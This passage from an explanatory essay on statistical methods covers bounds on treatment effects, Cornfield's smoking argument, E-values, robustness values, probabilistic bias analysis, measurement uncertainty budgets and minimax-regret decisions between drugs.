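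In a study comparing two treatments, the missing data are the outcomes people would have had with the other treatment. Suppose that 80% of patients got a standard drug, of whom half recovered, and 20% got a new one, of whom 90% recovered. If everyone had taken the standard drug, between 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% would have recovered, because we don't know how the other 20% of patients would have done on it. If everyone had taken the new drug, between 18% (0.2 × 0.9) and 98% would have recovered. The new drug could therefore be anywhere from 42 points worse to 58 points better. For a yes-or-no outcome and two treatments, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so the records alone are never enough to determine whether a treatment helps.

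Comparing groups can narrow the range of possible values. In Manski's example, records from three clinicians put the survival rate under a treatment between 40% and 70%, between 20% and 60%, and between 50% and 100%. If the three have similar patients, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 50% to 60%. The two widest ranges set both limits. The assumption that the patients are similar is partly testable, because ranges that did not overlap would show that they differ.

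### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

By the late 1950s, studies had found that smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the habit and the disease. Nobody could adjust for the gene, because nobody knew what it was. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), asked instead what properties such a gene would need to explain the association.

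Suppose smoking is harmless and the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by g. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers carry it, the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is

(1 + (g − 1)p₁) / (1 + (g − 1)p₀).

However large g is, this ratio stays below p₁/p₀. To explain the association, the gene must therefore be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If more than one non-smoker in nine carried it, it could not explain the association even if every smoker had it. For heavy smokers the relative risk was about 60, so at most about one non-smoker in 60 could carry whatever was responsible. Cornfield and colleagues wrote that nobody had found or even suggested such an agent.

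Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, judges that Cornfield and his colleagues could not truly refute every objection, but showed that the smoking hypothesis fitted the evidence as a whole much better than the alternatives. For example, the statistician Joseph Berkson had argued that the studies had recruited unusually healthy non-smokers. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have shrunk as the studies went on, much as the spurious benefit of the flu vaccine faded over the winter, but it grew.

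Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, turned the argument into a formula for any relative risk. Let the hidden cause be a times as common among exposed people as among the unexposed. The ratio above is largest when every exposed person has the cause, so that p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 1/a. It then equals

a × g / (a + g − 1).

Ding and VanderWeele prove that no hidden cause of that strength can inflate a relative risk by more than this factor. This holds whether the cause has two levels or many, and whether it is one variable or several acting together. Dividing an observed relative risk by the factor gives the smallest true value compatible with such a cause. In their example, the observed relative risk is 2.1, with an interval of 1.4 to 3.1. If a and g are both 2, the factor is 4/3, and the corrected relative risk is at least 1.58, with an interval of 1.05 to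 2.33. If a is 2.5 and g is 3.5, the factor is 1.75, and the corrected relative risk is at least 1.20, with an interval that includes 1.

To reduce the sensitivity analysis to one number, set a and g equal and find the value at which the factor matches the whole observed relative risk RR. The answer, which VanderWeele and Ding later named the E-value, is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The E-value for a relative risk of 2.1 is 2.1 + √(2.1 × 1.1) = 3.6. To explain the result away, a hidden cause would need an association at least that strong with the exposure, the outcome or both. For a large early study of smoking, with a relative risk of 10.73, the E-value is 20.95. Even if a gene were 10.73 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and raised the risk of cancer 10.73 times, smokers would still have at least 1.91 times the risk of nonsmokers.

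### A threshold that does not improve with sample size

The E-value works on relative risks. For regressions, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrite the omitted variable bias in terms of two shares. Let A be the share of the variance in coffee drinking that the hidden cause explains. Let B be the share of the variance in lung damage that it explains, out of what coffee leaves unexplained. If the study records no other variables, then

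bias = √(B × A/(1 − A)) × √(residual variance of Y / variance of X).

In the coffee example, where the slope converged to 0.30 although coffee was harmless, the residual variance was 1.91 and the variance of coffee drinking was 1. Smoking explained 9% of the variance in coffee drinking and 0.91/1.91 = 48% of the remaining variance in lung damage. The formula gives √(0.48 × 0.09/0.91) × 1.38 = 0.30, the entire false effect.

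A researcher who has never recorded smoking can still ask how large A and B would have to be if they were equal. The bias reaches 0.30 when A²/(1 − A) = 0.09/1.91, which happens at A = 19.5%. Cinelli and Hazlett call this the robustness value. Any regression table contains enough to calculate it. Divide the square of the t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) by the degrees of freedom (roughly the sample size) to get f², and then

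robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

| Observations | t-value | Robustness value | Share needed to make the estimate non-significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 22 | 19.5% | 17.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 217 | 19.5% | 19.3% |

The t-value grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last, but the robustness value stays the same. The version in the last column also accounts for random error, so it rises with the sample size but never exceeds 19.5%.

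A cause that explains less than 19.5% of the variance in coffee drinking can still remove the whole effect if it explains enough of the variance in lung damage. Smoking explains only 9% of the variance in coffee drinking, but it removes the effect because it explains so much of the lung damage. In the extreme case, a hidden cause that accounted for all the remaining variance in lung damage would need to explain only 4.5% of the variance in coffee drinking. Cinelli and Hazlett recommend reporting the 4.5% figure next to the robustness value.

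Huang and McCartan extend the measure to studies that use an instrument, so researchers can compare how much violation of its assumptions each method can tolerate. They argue that choosing a method implies a belief about how badly the assumptions of the others fail.

### When is a hidden cause too strong to be plausible?

An E-value of 3.6 or a robustness value of 19.5% is useful only when someone judges whether a hidden cause of that strength exists. Many papers treat the number alone as evidence of robustness. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index*, a study of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, reports an E-value of 1.73 and concludes that its result is moderately robust. But the E-value depends only on the relative risk, so a relative risk of about 1.22 gives 1.73 however many confounders the researchers adjusted for. Having had pre-eclampsia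 before raises a woman's risk several times over, so if a study had not recorded it, an E-value of 1.73 would be little reason to trust the result.

The flu vaccine is a useful test because vaccinated people had a relative risk of 0.39 before the flu season, which the vaccine could not have caused. For a relative risk below 1, the formula uses the inverse, here 2.56, which gives an E-value of 4.6. If confounding caused the lower risk, differences that strong really did exist between the two groups, at least in combination.

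Several weak hidden causes can together bias an estimate as much as one strong cause, but researchers usually picture one variable at a time. *Too threatened to try*, a study of why scientists neglect some rays and skates, reports E-values from about 2.3 to 18 and calls the two largest effects safe from any plausible single unmeasured variable. For example, five independent hidden causes might each be 1.5 times as common among the exposed and each multiply the risk by 1.5. Each can inflate the relative risk by a factor of up to 1.5 × 1.5/2 = 1.125, and all five together by up to 1.125⁵ = 1.8. The E-value for 1.8 is 3.0, twice the strength of any of the five.

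Researchers often judge plausibility by comparing the hidden cause with a recorded one. Cinelli and Hazlett do this with a survey of people from Darfur, in western Sudan, which found that people injured in attacks had more favourable attitudes to peace. The estimated effect was 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a robustness value of 13.9%. Within a village, the bombing was crude and the attackers knew little about their victims, but they singled out women for sexual violence. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore argue that sex was probably the strongest influence on who in a village was harmed. A hidden cause as strong as sex would leave at least 77% of the estimated effect. One three times as strong would leave at least 32%, though the remaining effect might not be statistically significant.

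This argument depends on the claim about how strong a hidden cause could be. Suppose the coffee researcher had recorded age, which explained 1% of the variance in coffee drinking and 5% of the remaining variance in lung damage. If the researcher assumed that no hidden cause was more than three times as strong as age, they would put the bias at no more than about 0.09 and conclude that coffee does most of the damage. But smoking is at least nine times as strong as age in both respects. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that researchers in this field warn against using recorded variables to judge unrecorded ones.

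The comparison can also go wrong in older methods, which estimate the strength of the recorded variable from a regression that includes the treatment. If the recorded and hidden variables both affect the treatment, adjusting for the treatment distorts the comparison because it is a common effect of the two. Cinelli and Hazlett correct this error, but their bound covers only the part of the hidden cause that is unrelated to the recorded variables. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that earlier methods can give wrong conclusions about robustness when the hidden cause and the recorded variables are correlated.

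Defenders of these measures accept that using them requires judgement. Ding and VanderWeele regard the single number as the minimum to report, and recommend a table of corrected estimates for many combinations of a and g, including extreme ones. Cinelli and Hazlett argue that the measures improve debate, because critics who raise possible confounding and researchers who deny it must both discuss how much there could be. This defence is fair, and the alternative is often no sensitivity analysis at all. Of 64 non-experimental papers with a clear causal strategy in three leading political science journals in 2017, only four contained a formal one. But *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that using such measures usually requires direct judgements about how large the bias could be. A researcher who can make those judgements might as well state them as probabilities.

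### A probability distribution for the bias

Probabilistic bias analysis does this by simulation. For the coffee study it would work as follows.

1. Draw a value for the effect of smoking on the lungs and a value for how much more coffee drinkers smoke, from distributions based on other studies.
2. Multiply them to get the bias, and subtract it from the estimate.
3. Add a random draw with the study's standard error.
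4. Repeat this many thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the results.

If the simulated biases follow a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, the result is centred at 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and its variance is 0.1² plus the squared standard error.

| Observations | Usual 95% interval | Interval with uncertain bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 to 0.57 | −0.23 to 0.43 |
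| 10,000 | 0.27 to 0.33 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.297 to 0.303 | −0.10 to 0.30 |

The new interval contains the true value, zero, at every sample size, and it barely shrinks beyond 10,000 people. Empirical calibration uses the same arithmetic but estimates the distribution of the bias from controls. Here the distribution comes from judgement, so a different judgement changes the interval. With a million people, someone who thought the bias was about 0.05, give or take 0.05, would get an interval of 0.15 to 0.35, which excludes the true value.

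Most studies could be biased in more than one way. In a 2005 paper on multiple-bias modelling, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland proposed assigning probability distributions to hidden confounding, selection and measurement error together, so that the final interval reflects all three. Zwahlen cites the paper as one of the works that have made explicit models of bias more important in epidemiology.

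In Bayesian terms, the distribution of the bias is a prior that the data cannot correct. The statistician Paul Gustafson has studied such cases, in which the posterior narrows as data arrive but towards a distribution that still has some width. In the survey, a researcher with unlimited replies knows that the population figure is 0.42 + 0.4q but still learns nothing about q. If every value of q is equally likely beforehand, the posterior for the population figure is flat from 42% to 82%, and its 95% interval is 43% to 81%. If the prior for q instead centres on 70%, with a 95% chance that q is between 40% and 93%, the interval is 58% to 79%.

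If the prior describes how often each kind of world occurs, these intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, averaged over the possible worlds. In any particular world, they may contain it every time or never. For example, if the population is evenly split, the interval from 58% to 79% excludes the true value of 50% in every large survey.

Kline (2026), in *Repairing Locally Misspecified GMM*, considers studies with many instruments, where the instruments' faults can be treated as draws from a common distribution and the data can be used to estimate its mean and variance. Suppose three influences on a crop's supply shift its price by 1, 2 and 3 units, and the true slope of demand is −2. Each influence also adds 0.5 to demand directly, which an instrument should not do. The quantity sold then changes by −1.5, −3.5 and −5.5 respectively. The usual method fits a line through the origin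 and gets a slope of −1.79. Fitting a line with an intercept gives the true slope of −2 and an intercept of 0.5, which is the average fault.

The correction depends on the faults being unrelated to the strength of the instruments. If the direct effects were 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the changes in quantity would be −1.5, −3 and −4.5. These lie exactly on a line through the origin with a slope of −1.5, so the correction would not detect the faults. Kline assumes that nobody can say beforehand which instruments are worse. Under that assumption, the method also gives wider standard errors, which allow for the faults as well as random error. When the method was applied to a well-known study that used season of birth to estimate how much schooling adds to earnings, the estimates depended much less on which other variables the analyst included.

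### Error budgets and doubts about the errors

Metrologists list the possible errors of a measurement in an uncertainty budget, with a standard uncertainty for each. Some of these uncertainties come from repeated readings, and others from calibration certificates, earlier experiments or judgement. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties. The table shows an invented budget, in millimetres, for the length of a tabletop.

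| Source | With 10 readings | With 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the ruler | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alignment of the ruler | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Temperature | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Scatter of readings | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Combined | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Taking a hundred times as many readings would reduce the combined uncertainty by about a tenth, while using a ruler with half the calibration uncertainty would reduce it from 0.62 to 0.44. An uncertainty budget is useful mainly because it shows which improvements would reduce the uncertainty most, which a single standard error cannot show.

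A budget can include only the errors that someone thought of, and its entries may be too small. Bailey's record of past measurements suggests that they often are. The physicist Glen Cowan proposed in 2019 that analysts treat the stated systematic errors as uncertain themselves. Under this approach, the interval around the average widens when measurements disagree, and outliers count for less.

Large errors become much more common if some stated uncertainties are too small. Suppose that three in four are right and the fourth is a third of its correct size. Errors larger than twice the stated uncertainty then occur 16% of the time instead of 4.6%, and errors larger than five times occur 2.4% of the time instead of almost never. Bailey found the same 16% and 2.4% for pairs of measurements in particle physics, but I chose the one in four and the factor of three to fit those figures, so the match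 doesn't prove that errors arise this way. Under these assumptions, an interval would have to extend 3.8 stated uncertainties each way, instead of 1.96, to contain the truth 95% of the time.

### One figure or a range

Many researchers dislike ranges. Manski describes a long dispute with colleagues who think that empirical work is useful only if it produces an exact estimate. When answers are missing, researchers usually assume that they are missing at random, which in the survey means that people who didn't reply have similar views to those who did. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible except in an ideal randomised trial, where chance determines which of each patient's two possible outcomes is unobserved. He blames "the lure of incredible certitude" on incentives, because journals reward strong findings and the public wants simple answers.

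He also objects when researchers change the question to get an exact answer. An instrument, for example, may identify a treatment's effect only for the people whose treatment it changed. Economists call this a local average treatment effect, and supporters of such designs have hailed a "credibility revolution". Manski replies that a policymaker usually needs the effect on everyone, and quotes Tukey's line "Far better an approximate answer to the right question". Climate researchers have a similar habit. Several dozen groups run climate models, nobody can show which is best, and most studies average them into one projection. Manski and two colleagues proposed keeping all the credible models and choosing a policy that does tolerably well under each.

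There is also a case for claiming more than a range. Kyle Stanford wrote that most thinkers see no reason to "believe the least we can get away with" when the evidence entitles them to more. The agnostic range does not rank 70% as more plausible than 42%, although 42% requires every nonrespondent to say no, and few people would bet on that at even odds. A probability distribution can express this difference, but the researcher has to choose a prior, and the survey cannot show which prior is better. The chance that most of the population would say yes is 80% under the flat prior for q and above 99.9% under the one centred on 70%.

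The choice of method therefore depends on who has to be convinced and what is already known. A range suits readers who disagree about the assumptions, because all of them can accept the widest row of the table. Sensitivity analysis suits a debate about one conclusion. In the survey, the majority for yes disappears only if fewer than 20% of nonrespondents would say yes, and readers can judge whether that is plausible without agreeing on a prior. A distribution is worth the extra work when several biases act together and other studies show how large each tends to be. An exact estimate can be reported alongside any of the three, but it is misleading when reported alone.

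### Choosing between two options with only bounds

Sometimes people must decide before they can narrow the range. Suppose a health service must choose between the standard drug, which would cure between 40% and 60% of patients, and a new one, which would cure between 18% and 98%. Neither is certain to be better. A cautious rule called maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Here that is the standard drug, which would cure at least 40% of patients, compared with at least 18% for the new one.

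Manski prefers to compare regrets. The regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result one could have chosen knowing the truth. The minimax-regret rule is to pick the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Choice | Worst situation for this choice | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Standard drug for all | Standard cures 40%, new cures 98% | 58 points |
| New drug for all | Standard cures 60%, new cures 18% | 42 points |
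| New drug for 58%, standard for 42% | Either of the above | 24 points |

If everyone must get the same drug, the minimax-regret choice is the new one. With two options, this rule amounts to choosing the one whose range has the higher midpoint, here 58% against 50%. If the service may split its patients, it minimizes its maximum regret by giving the new drug to 58/(58 + 42) = 58% of them. If the new drug is 58 points better, giving the old drug to the other 42% loses 0.42 × 58, or about 24 points, averaged over all patients. If the new drug is 42 points worse, giving it to 58% loses 0.58 × 42, which is also about 24 points.

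An extra assumption can reverse the choice. If doctors gave the new drug to patients who were healthier to begin with, the patients who got the standard drug would have recovered at most 90% of the time on the new one, and those who got the new drug would have recovered at least 50% of the time on the standard one. The ranges become 50% to 60% for the standard drug and 18% to 90% for the new one. The largest regrets are now 40 points for the standard drug and 42 for the new one, so the standard drug is narrowly the better choice. The best split changes only from 58% to 49% of patients on the new drug, which is a practical reason to split when the assumptions are in doubt.

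Manski calls such a choice reasonable, without claiming it is optimal, because nobody can identify the best option without knowing more. Minimax regret also lets extreme cases determine the decision however unlikely they are, so a service with good grounds for a probability distribution should use that distribution to choose the drug with the higher expected cure rate. But the regret rule compares well with the usual medical practice of keeping the standard treatment unless a trial rejects the hypothesis of no difference. That practice allows a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting one, and ignores how much patients would lose by each mistake, whereas regret multiplies the chance of a mistake by the size of that loss.

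Splitting also creates a randomised trial if the service assigns the drugs at random. The patients' recovery rates would then soon show which drug is better.
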